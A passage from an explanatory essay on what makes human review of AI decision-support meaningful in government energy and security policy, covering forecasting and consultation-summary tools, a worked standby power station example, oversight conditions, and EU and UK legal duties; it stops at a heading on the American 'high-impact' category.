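# Meaningful human review of AI decision-support in government energy and security policy

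## AI tools that advise on energy and security policy

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) decision-support tools in energy and security policy. These tools produce forecasts, rankings or text to inform decisions that a person formally takes, such as how much reserve power to buy for the winter or which country's unrest deserves diplomatic attention this month. Governments that adopt them usually promise that somebody will review the output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be an analyst, a senior official or the minister. Which errors a reviewer can catch depends a good deal on the kind of tool and on how much of its working the reviewer sees.

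In September 2026, Britain's energy department set out its thinking in *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system*, a call for evidence that will feed into a national strategy. The department sees uses for AI in running the electricity system (including forecasting supply and demand), planning and maintaining equipment, managing how customers use energy, and research. It thinks it plausible that, over the next two to five years, AI will spread through the energy system while objectives, governance and accountability stay as they are. In that case, people would still make the decisions, with more advice from AI. The department also tells respondents that AI may help to analyse their replies.

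### The kinds of tool

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the publicly owned body that runs Britain's electricity system, uses a forecasting tool called Quartz Solar to help its control room decide how much generation to hold in reserve. That decision depends partly on how much sunshine will fall on the country's solar panels. The tool, which NESO developed with Open Climate Fix, applies machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer) to satellite images and weather data. It predicts solar output up to 36 hours ahead and updates the prediction every minute. NESO estimates in *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* that the tool saves about £30 million a year.

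Demand forecasting has remained more manual. NESO (2025) described a team that prepares national demand forecasts for each half hour, which staff then update manually through the day. It also began studying whether machine learning could make these updates. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026) lists an AI demand-forecasting tool among the capabilities the operator is introducing.

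A forecast is more useful when it includes a probability. According to NESO's *Winter Outlook 2026/27* (2026), demand has roughly a 50% chance in any given winter of exceeding the "average cold spell" peak, NESO's headline figure for peak demand. An official given only the figure could badly misread it as a maximum.

A planning model takes assumptions about costs, demand and weather and computes the cheapest, or otherwise best, energy system that satisfies them. It does not predict that anyone will build that system. If the assumptions are poor, the advice can be useless even when the calculations are correct. NESO uses geospatial modelling platforms to develop the Strategic Spatial Energy Plan, which concerns where in Britain new energy infrastructure should go. Planners mostly use AI to get answers faster. In the appendix to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*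 (2025), the department's electricity office describes a framework that combines conventional optimisation with AI and reaches comparable results in less time. Faster computation does not improve the assumptions, although AI may help with those too. The United Nations University policy brief *Employing Domain-Informed AI for Energy Planning and Decarbonization under Uncertainty* points out that long-term grid planning generally relies on historical weather that is unlikely to persist, and proposes using AI to bring climate projections into the models.

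In security policy, conflict early-warning systems estimate where violence is likely to break out or get worse. The European Union has run one since 2012, according to *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, published by the EU's security-studies institute (EUISS). The German Federal Foreign Office has a data tool called PREVIEW. PeaceLab Blog's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) says the ministry has invested heavily in such analysis, but adds that prevention also requires somebody to connect the risk analysis to a body that takes decisions. Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2025) report agreement at a European Commission workshop that AI-driven tools have to work alongside traditional qualitative analysis.

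Intelligence agencies face a flood of material and need to triage it, that is, to sort it so that analysts read the most important items first. Public detail is thin here, as one would expect. The U.S. Department of Energy, which has its own intelligence office because of its nuclear responsibilities, says that it is developing and deploying tools for intelligence and counterintelligence analysis based on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that write text in response to a request. The stated aim is to improve the "timeliness, accuracy, and impact of finished intelligence products". Triage is a plausible part of that, though the department does not name it. (Military systems, where the time pressure can be far worse, are a separate matter.)

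Governments also use language models to summarise responses to public consultations. The best-documented case is Consult, a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the official record, DSIT's *Consult*, the tool first classifies each written response as agreeing or disagreeing with a proposal. It then extracts topics from batches of responses, merges duplicates, rewords the topics in neutral terms, and assigns each response to the topics it covers. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in around two hours. That review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The US energy department's PermitAI can also summarise public comments on energy projects, and can search 120,000 documents from fifty years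 of environmental reviews.

DSIT tested Consult against people, which few owners of these tools report doing. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser's labels counted as correct. On themes, Consult matched the senior adviser 62% of the time, and the two advisers did so 70–73% of the time. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so part of the tool's apparent error comes from the vagueness of the task. Consult took three minutes to label a sample that took the people six hours. The test involved a handful of people and did not measure whether an official looking at the tool's labels would notice the wrong ones.

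That last question matters because the UK government has promised that officials "will always review the themes" and that the design keeps experts "in the loop". A human in the loop is a person who must approve an output before it takes effect, but the term doesn't specify how carefully they must review it. It covers both an official who rereads hundreds of the original responses and one who glances at a dashboard and clicks. The pressure on reviewing officials will probably grow, since demand for Consult already exceeds capacity and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) registration page gives 2027 for a rollout across all departments.

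Drafting leaves the fewest traces of any use of these tools. The US energy department reports that its in-house generative AI suite has more than 7,000 users and has saved thousands of hours, but these figures do not measure how much machine-written text ends up in advice to decision-makers.

### From data to minister

Raw data usually goes through several steps before it reaches a minister, and each step discards information. NESO's annual assessment of the coming winter shows how much is lost. NESO describes the assessment as a statistical simulation and does not present it as AI, but an AI forecast would go through the same steps.

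The model uses weather records going back to 1987, the availability of power stations and expected demand to simulate 30,000 winters. For the headline peak, NESO takes the median of the highest demand in each simulated winter. It also reduces the supply figure to what it can count on when the system is under stress. In NESO's illustration, 28 GW of wind turbines count as 3.9 GW (a gigawatt, GW, is a billion watts, about the output of a large power station). Analysts then subtract demand and a reserve requirement from the reduced supply figure to get the margin. NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) gives a margin of 5.9 GW for winter 2026/27.

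By then the margin no longer includes dates, so it cannot show that January looks tighter than November. NESO cautions against reading it as a forecast of the smallest surplus on any particular day, and publishes a separate day-by-day analysis for that purpose. The definitions are missing too. A margin of 5.9 GW, which NESO equates to about 9.5% of peak demand, implies a peak of about 62 GW. Yet NESO reported an actual peak of 47.3 GW for the previous winter, the highest since March 2018. The two figures describe different winters, and the larger one also includes demand that small local generators meet before it reaches the national transmission network. An official who compared them directly would be out by about 15 GW.

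A briefing can also omit the reason an estimate changed. NESO raised its estimate of the same winter's margin from 5.5 GW in June 2026 to 5.9 GW in autumn, mainly because it had improved its method of calculation. Its view of the winter had hardly changed. NESO explains this on its website, but whoever writes a one-page briefing decides whether to include the explanation. A minister shown only the two numbers would naturally conclude that the winter had become safer.

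Each step can have its own reviewer. A data specialist can spot a faulty series, a modeller can test the assumptions, an analyst can compare the result with other evidence, a senior official can query the draft briefing, and the minister can ask questions. But each reviewer works from what the previous step passed on, so the minister cannot find an error in the weather data by reading the briefing carefully. Consult works in a similar way. Readers of a consultation report see themes, and the software is designed to leave the respondents' "for" and "against" out of them. DSIT lets officials edit any output they disagree with, but this helps only if they go back to the responses.

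Briefings still have to summarise, because nobody can take a minister through 30,000 winters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence for Energy Planning and Transition* (2026), a briefing note on AI in national energy planning, argues that the main risks are more institutional than technical. One risk it names is "opaque model authority", in which a figure carries weight because a model produced it, but nobody in the room can explain how. As a remedy, the note proposes traceability from data to decision, so that someone can follow a number back to its source.

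### Why policy advice is a special case

Policy advice concerns general choices, such as how much reserve power to buy. Most of what researchers know about human review comes from laboratory tasks or from two other settings in which officials use automated tools.

Decisions about individuals, such as those on benefit claims, visas and tax investigations, are numerous and similar, so an organisation can count its errors. Each also affects a person who knows the facts of the case and has good reason to complain if the machine gets them wrong. Policy advice has no such person to catch mistakes, because a bad energy forecast costs millions of bill-payers a few pounds each, and none of them can notice the error. DSIT's record for Consult states that the tool makes no decisions, "so no appeals process exists". Policy advice and individual decisions also carry different legal duties.

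The other setting is real-time grid control, where staff keep supply and demand in balance from minute to minute. According to the UK government, the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. Scheduling power stations up to a day ahead involves a largely manual process of 47 steps, according to NESO's *Volta* project page. Operators are short of time, and more automation could make review harder. In a scenario meant to stretch thinking, the government imagines an operator who is accountable for the security of the network but cannot meaningfully scrutinise a system that processes thousands of variables a second. Operators do, however, find out quickly from the grid if an instruction was wrong.

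A policy adviser normally has days or weeks to think but gets almost no feedback. Advisers can check a winter forecast against the outcome only once a year, so ten years of experience provide ten observations, from a power system that kept changing over that time. Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. NESO's 47.3 GW peak fell within its forecast range, but a wide enough range would include nearly any winter's peak. If a government pays for reserve power that it never needs, the spending may have been wasteful or sensible insurance. A reviewer of policy advice therefore makes few decisions, each with a great deal of money or safety at stake, and seldom learns whether the last one was right.

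The evidence on the tools described here mainly concerns policy advice and control rooms, and most of it comes from the governments and agencies that own the tools. It is good evidence of the tools' existence and purpose, but weak evidence of how well anyone checks them.

### The standby power station

In a hypothetical country about the size of Britain but with much less spare supply, a ministry must decide in October whether to pay to keep a 2 GW power station on standby through the winter. Peak demand in an average winter is 55 GW, but the ministry's AI model forecasts a peak of 60 GW this year. Dependable supply is 59 GW, after discounting capacity that may not be available at the peak, as when 28 GW of wind is counted as 3.9 GW.

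If the forecast is right, the country will be 1 GW short at the peak without the station and will have 1 GW to spare with it. If the winter is average, there will be 4 GW to spare without the station, and the ministry will have paid for capacity it didn't need. The case for paying depends on the forecast being 5 GW above the average, so a reviewer needs to find out why it is that much higher.

The reviewer also needs to know how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the forecast for peak demand is a bell curve centered on 60 GW, and supply is fixed at 59 GW. The chance of a shortfall then depends on the curve's standard deviation, which measures how wide it is. About two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the middle.

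| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance of a shortfall without the station | Chance of a shortfall with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 84% | 16% |
| 2 GW | 69% | 31% |
| 4 GW | 60% | 40% |

The station removes most of the risk of a shortfall if the range of forecast peak demand is narrow, but only reduces it from 60% to 40% if the range is wide. In the second case, the ministry might do better to spend the money on something else or buy much more than 2 GW. A briefing that reads "forecast peak 60 GW, dependable supply 59 GW" is accurate in all three cases.

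## What makes human review meaningful

An official at the ministry deciding on the standby power station could review the forecast, as promised, and still miss a serious error. Data protection regulators have gone furthest in trying to define what else a review needs. Their definitions were written for automated decisions about individuals, so they need some adapting before they fit a forecast of winter demand.

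Regulators first worried that organisations would evade EU law's restriction on decisions based solely on automated processing by having somebody approve whatever the computer produced. European data protection guidelines rule this out by requiring oversight that is meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The Dutch data protection authority (AP) quotes this phrase in a consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what it requires. The phrase covers sham review well enough, but it doesn't help much when an official tries hard and still misses an error.

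The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, goes further by including results in its definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, but improvement can be a low standard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports an audit of MIDAS, the software Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. The audit found that 93% of the automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may not have been alike, but if the reviewers account for the difference, they greatly improved the decisions and still got nearly half of their fraud findings wrong.

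The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights states in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Tom Crick, a government chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. A reviewer can meet this standard without changing any decisions, because it concerns how the reviewer reaches a view. The standard remains a recommendation, and the campaign group Privacy International notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline for replying has passed without any commitments.

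### Five conditions

The definitions differ, but their practical requirements overlap a good deal. The reviewer needs information, competence, time, independence and authority. The EDPS and the AP discuss all five. The committee names information and independence, and Crick adds permission and practical power to act in the time available. Crootof and colleagues come to nearly the same list. They consider it fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision when that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make it.

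Reviewers need information beyond the model's inputs. The AP warns that if assessors have no room to consider additional factors, the decision may still count as solely automated. An energy analyst who sees only the data that went into the forecast can check the calculation but will probably not discover that a large steelworks closed last month.

A competent reviewer knows the subject and understands, at least in general terms, how the tool reaches its results. The AP points out that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision without one. It suggests that a team may have to do the review, since few people know both power systems and machine learning well. It sets no minimum review time, because a sensible figure depends on the decision.

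Reviewers can easily lose their independence without anybody giving an improper order. When Polish employment offices introduced a system for profiling jobseekers, the staff handbook mentioned that the software recorded every change. The AP reports that staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely went against the algorithm. An analyst whose minister has already announced the standby contract is in a similar position, even if the department's procedures invite criticism.

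The EDPS gives an example of missing authority from England, where the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

One person in a ministry will rarely satisfy all five conditions. The minister has authority but little time, and the modeller who understands the forecast best may never meet the minister.

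### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers came to the problem through autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but not on what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin by explaining why a human presence isn't enough. A person may have too little information or too few options, as when their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone whose actions affect the outcome may not understand what the system can do.

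Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, roughly, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into necessary conditions for control over a machine.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that "reasons" covers goals, plans, norms and values, and that "system" includes the organisation around the software. Suppose a ministry uses a planning model that minimises total cost, but also wants to spare remote areas from long power cuts. If nobody builds that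 aim into the model or into how officials use its results, the advice will be the same however much the ministry cares about it, so tracking fails even though the calculation is correct.

A system can also respond to a nearby reason and miss a more distant one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats this problem as central. A planning model told to keep the risk of a shortfall below 5% as cheaply as possible might rely on paying factories to shut down on cold days. This would meet the target but defeat its purpose if the government wanted secure power to keep the factories running.

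The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must understand the system's capabilities and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. Naming somebody arbitrarily doesn't count. Kozlovski stresses that the person needs the training and the practical means to act on the responsibility. The person doesn't have to be the most senior one involved. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific models, notes that it suits systems involving many people, as long as both conditions hold for some of them. A minister therefore doesn't have to understand the forecasting model if a responsible official does.

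Tracking can catch a problem that the five conditions could easily miss, since a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time may check every figure in a model designed around the wrong goal. But a system could satisfy both tracking and tracing without anyone looking at a particular output, such as this October's forecast, so someone must also review individual outputs.

Kozlovski notes that the relevant reasons may not favour a single option, a difficulty that matters more for policy than for most uses of AI. A ministry might have equally good grounds for buying reserve power and for spending the money on insulating homes. If a tool recommends one of them, it makes a choice that the reasons don't determine, and a reviewer who looks only for errors will not find any.

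### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who put a person in the loop rarely say what they want the person to do, according to Crootof and colleagues, who list nine possible roles. One person can fill several at once. Applied to the ministry's 60 GW forecast, the roles might look like this:

| Role | What the person might do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Find an error, adjust for circumstances that the model ignores, or counter a bias |
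| Resilience | Produce a forecast by other means if the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give the public reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show the people affected that a person considered their interests |
| Accountability | Take the blame or the legal consequences if the decision goes wrong |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the ministry did something about the risks of AI |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
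| Warm body | Keep a job that would otherwise disappear |
| Interface | Help colleagues to use the software |

When a government promises review, most people have the corrective role in mind. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are really stand-ins. Everyday language makes this harder to spot. Wilson, Swana and colleagues observe in *Humanwashing* (2026) that keeping a friend "in the loop" means keeping the friend informed, whereas an engineer's control loop sends instructions back to the machine. An official who receives a copy of every forecast is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

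Sign-off is not review either. A signature records that somebody approved the advice, and an official can provide one without reading past the title.

Legal accountability determines who answers for a bad decision, but that person may have had no chance of preventing it. Crootof and colleagues call someone who takes the blame in this way a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" if blaming them also shields the technology and those who designed or bought it. If a ministry blames the duty analyst for a forecast that nobody could have checked in an afternoon, it has accountability of a sort without meaningful review. The AP insists that responsibility should stay with the organisation and not fall on the assessor alone.

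An affected person's right to object is also separate, because it belongs to somebody outside the organisation and is usually used after the decision. Crick proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. Controllability is whether the people responsible can intervene in practice, authority is whether their organisation lets them, and contestability is whether those affected can find out what happened and challenge it. He argues that if any of the three is missing, a human in the loop can hide that the organisation has handed the decision to the machine. That seems right for individual decisions, but in energy policy contestability has to come mostly from parliaments, auditors and outside experts.

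### A counterfactual test

Wilson and colleagues advise people who hear the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has. For policy advice, that question can become a test: review is meaningful to the extent that it would probably have changed the outcome if the advice had been materially flawed. The test is counterfactual, so it applies even when the advice was sound.

A flaw is material if correcting it would change what a sensible decision-maker with the ministry's aims would do. Suppose the 60 GW forecast includes 5 GW for data centres that have applied for a grid connection but won't open until the summer. Without them, the forecast falls to 55 GW, the peak in an average winter. If the standard deviation is 2 GW, the chance of a shortfall without the standby station drops from 69% to about 2%, and the ministry loses most of its reason to pay for the station. Correcting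 an error of 0.1 GW would reduce the chance only from 69% to 67%, which wouldn't change the decision.

For the data-centre error to change the outcome, somebody has to notice it, report it, and then either make the decision or persuade the person who does. Suppose the chance of noticing the error is 60%, the chance of reporting it once noticed is 70%, and the chance that a report changes the decision is 50%. The error then changes the outcome 21% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). Information, competence and time matter most for noticing, independence for reporting, and authority for changing the decision. If software explained the forecast so well that the reviewer was certain to notice the error, the chance of changing the outcome would rise only to 35%.

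At the bottom of the scale, review is a formality that would rarely change the outcome even if the advice were wrong. There is no natural cut-off for meaningful review, and a ministry should presumably want a higher chance of correcting wrong advice on a billion-pound contract than on a routine update.

### Hard cases

When a diligent reviewer has always agreed with a model because the model has always been right, the review is still meaningful under the counterfactual test if the reviewer would have caught most material flaws. This test gives a better answer than a strict reading of the EDPS definition, which would rule the review out because it has never improved a decision. However, someone who approves everything unread would have the same record, so the ministry would need other evidence, such as how the reviewer responds to errors the ministry has planted. If the model really is that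 reliable, even a meaningful review may not be worth the time and money it takes.

A test of human review has to compare how likely a reviewer is to change flawed advice with how likely they are to change sound advice. A reviewer who rejects 30% of advice at random looks more independent than a diligent one who rejects less, but the random reviewer stops flawed and sound advice equally often, so the difference is zero. If 10 of every 100 pieces of advice are flawed, this reviewer will on average stop 3 of them along with 27 sound ones, which is probably worse than having no reviewer.

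On its own, a minister's review of a one-page summary is a formality with respect to the data-centre error. But the test concerns the outcome, so the ministry can still pass if an analyst would have caught the error before anybody wrote the summary. The minister may also be the best person to catch other flaws, such as a recommendation that ignores something voters care about. Dividing the work like this is reasonable as long as somebody is actually responsible for checking the inputs. If the analyst assumes that the modellers checked them, and the minister assumes that the analyst did, nobody catches the error even though three sets of people have reviewed the forecast.

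Finally, review fails when an analyst sees the flaw but cannot stop the advice, as it would have for Ofqual's advisory group however good its judgment. The analyst needs a reliable way to reach somebody who can act, and a fair chance that this person will listen. A veto would be an odd remedy in a democracy, where elected ministers are supposed to be able to overrule officials.

Suppose the warning does reach the minister, who pays for the power station anyway. If the minister wants insurance against other power stations breaking down, and would have paid for it even if the forecast had been 55 GW, then the error was not material and the review has worked. If the minister goes ahead only because the decision has already been announced, the review has failed. These cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards, since a minister can usually find another reason for a decision when the original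 one no longer holds. It would help if the ministry wrote down, before the review, which findings would change its decision.

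## What the rules require when AI advises and an official decides

No statute in the EU, the UK or the US requires a ministry to show that its reviewers would have caught a bad forecast. Most statutory oversight duties apply to automated decisions about people or to safety components, the parts of a system that protect people from harm or could hurt them by failing. Policy advice is usually neither, so these duties mostly don't apply to it.

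The argument is roughly right for the EU's AI Act and for data protection law, but weaker for the US, where the main federal policy on AI also covers effects on infrastructure. It also omits some much older duties that courts impose on officials regardless of what software they use.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

Most of the AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequately checking it. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A ministry would have to assign oversight to people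 with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

These articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well. Neither mentions time, unless "support" includes it, and neither protects an analyst whose minister has already announced the result. Article 14 requires only that people be able to oversee the system, so a ministry could comply fully even if its reviewers caught no errors. The Act sets stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

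Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly harms them. Both articles exclude the Act's critical-infrastructure category, which includes the energy systems. A household that lost power because of a high-risk grid system could not use Article 86 to find out why.

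### Whether an energy forecast is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make a system high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, its energy entry covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this entry as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

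*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that serves only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Software that decides which districts to disconnect during an emergency would probably qualify as high-risk, but a forecast that helps a ministry decide in October how much reserve to buy probably would not. Months of other decisions separate the forecast from any blackout, and buying reserves is not obviously part of "operating" the supply. Somebody could still argue that a bad forecast endangers health, because blackouts can kill people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification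 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with classification, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A ministry cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by promising human review. The draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Listed systems are not high-risk if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update*, 2026). This exception might cover a tool that only prepares material for an official, but it probably would not cover a forecast on which the whole case for a contract rests.

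The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A demand forecast that an energy ministry uses for both energy security and market planning would not qualify. A foreign ministry's conflict-warning tool might qualify. Even without the exclusion, Annex III does not list advice on foreign policy.

### Which dates now apply

Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. The July regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

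| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| General date, which covers Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

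The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 86, the right to an explanation, among the postponed provisions. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed, so until December 2027 it is unclear which systems that right covers. The 2030 deadline covers systems that enter service before the high-risk rules take effect. If their developers change the design significantly after that point, the rules apply sooner.

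Two of the Act's lighter duties do apply to policy advice. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers every organisation that deploys AI, including a ministry with a low-risk forecasting tool. Since July it has required these organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any particular person reaches a particular level. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An energy ministry could therefore publish an AI-drafted report without a label if an official had reviewed it and somebody took editorial responsibility. Article 50 does not define how careful the review must be.

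### Data protection covers decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises.

Under European guidelines, adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores borrowers. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the lending decisions. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply when an official always follows a model, but only if the model's output concerns an identifiable person.

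In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards for significant automated decisions. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog. They do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially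 influences the outcome.

Organisations have an incentive to describe their tools as mere support. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that most employers it examined thought they used automated recruitment tools only to support decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were making solely automated decisions.

A winter demand forecast does not involve profiling, which the legal definition quoted in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) describes as using personal data to evaluate aspects of a natural person, such as their health or economic situation. Consult, the UK government's tool for summarising consultations, may handle personal data in people's responses, but it produces a list of themes, not decisions about the people who responded. Energy policy involves profiling when a model selects individuals, for instance by choosing which households receive help with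 their bills. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers eligibility for essential public benefits, so such a model could also be high-risk in the EU.

### The duty to inquire

In English public law, by contrast, a minister has a duty to be properly informed whether or not a decision involves personal data. The leading case is *Tameside*, decided by the House of Lords in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could do this in time and directed it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. He lost in court. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary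 knew about the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without their help.

*Tameside* concerned a general decision on schools, not the profiling or scoring of individuals, so the duty that came out of it plainly covers policy. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the duty should require officials to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far they must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly says that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the provenance, relevance or quality of its key data inputs.

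This is a good argument, but courts apply a lenient standard. Huq cites *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 dispute over the reburial of Richard III, in which the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. Failing to make a further inquiry is not unlawful just because the inquiry would have been sensible. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, which is a version of *Wednesbury*, the traditional English test of whether an official decision is irrational. But the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information, and ministers have wide discretion over energy.

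Huq and Paul Craig, the author of a standard textbook on administrative law, disagree about whether this is strict enough. Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. If an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision, and the authority must then obtain it. The disagreement may matter less for policy advice, because a reserve-power contract seldom threatens fundamental rights. Craig's more searching review would then apply only if a court counted security of supply among the other important interests.

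In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores over a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat ministers as knowing everything their officials know. A minister does not have to read the whole file, but the briefing must include whatever the law requires the minister to consider. If a modeller knows that a forecast is unreliable but the final briefing omits the warning, the minister cannot later rely on the modeller's knowledge.

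Outsiders can sometimes obtain the model itself. In 2008, the drug company Eisai challenged the way NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, had consulted on an Alzheimer's drug. NICE had given the company a read-only version of its cost-effectiveness model. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a version that Eisai could run, so that it could test how changing the assumptions affected the results. For a planning model, this would be a much better check than a paragraph on methodology. But it only works if the government holds a consultation and someone outside has the skill to use the model.

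In a lecture, Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) considers how well suited judicial review is to examining AI in government and where it is not yet adequate. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, also has a project on automated decision-making by public bodies. Its definition, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, covers decisions made "using algorithmic processes and artificial intelligence", so the project could extend to tools that only advise. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the UK's current legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused".

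### Ofgem's guidance for the energy sector

The most detailed British advice on energy AI has no legal force of its own. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, which the energy regulator Ofgem published on 13 May 2026, sets out good practice for everyone involved with AI in the sector, from licensed companies to technology firms and government. Legislation and licence conditions prevail where they conflict with the guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself against the law. But a company that breaches its licence has broken the law even if an AI system caused the breach, and Ofgem can fine it up to 10% of its turnover.

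Ofgem recommends using AI alongside existing forecasting methods. An organisation should establish how accurate the forecast needs to be, check it for bias, and consider whether a traditional model would do better. It can combine several models and use the conventional ones to help explain the AI's output. It should also clearly explain the method and the factors that influence the predictions. For the ministry's 60 GW forecast, this might mean running last year's statistical model on the same data and asking why the two forecasts differ, which would give the reviewer a starting point that Article 14 alone would not.

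Ofgem calls a system a "black box" if its users cannot understand and quantify how it generates its output. It warns that a malfunction in such a system can look exactly like normal operation unless somebody checks. An organisation using such a system may need to corroborate the output against reliable data, research or expertise, and must then decide whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. Ofgem also advises organisations to let users escalate outputs that seem wrong, biased or opaque, and to keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions.

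The guidance recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and warns that people can trust AI too little as well as too much. It does not set a minimum time for review or suggest how to check whether reviewers catch errors. It also distinguishes somewhat too sharply between AI, which it says "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and other systems, which it says may be. A minister would find NESO's conventional simulation of 30,000 winters about as hard to question as many neural networks.

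### The American "high-impact" category

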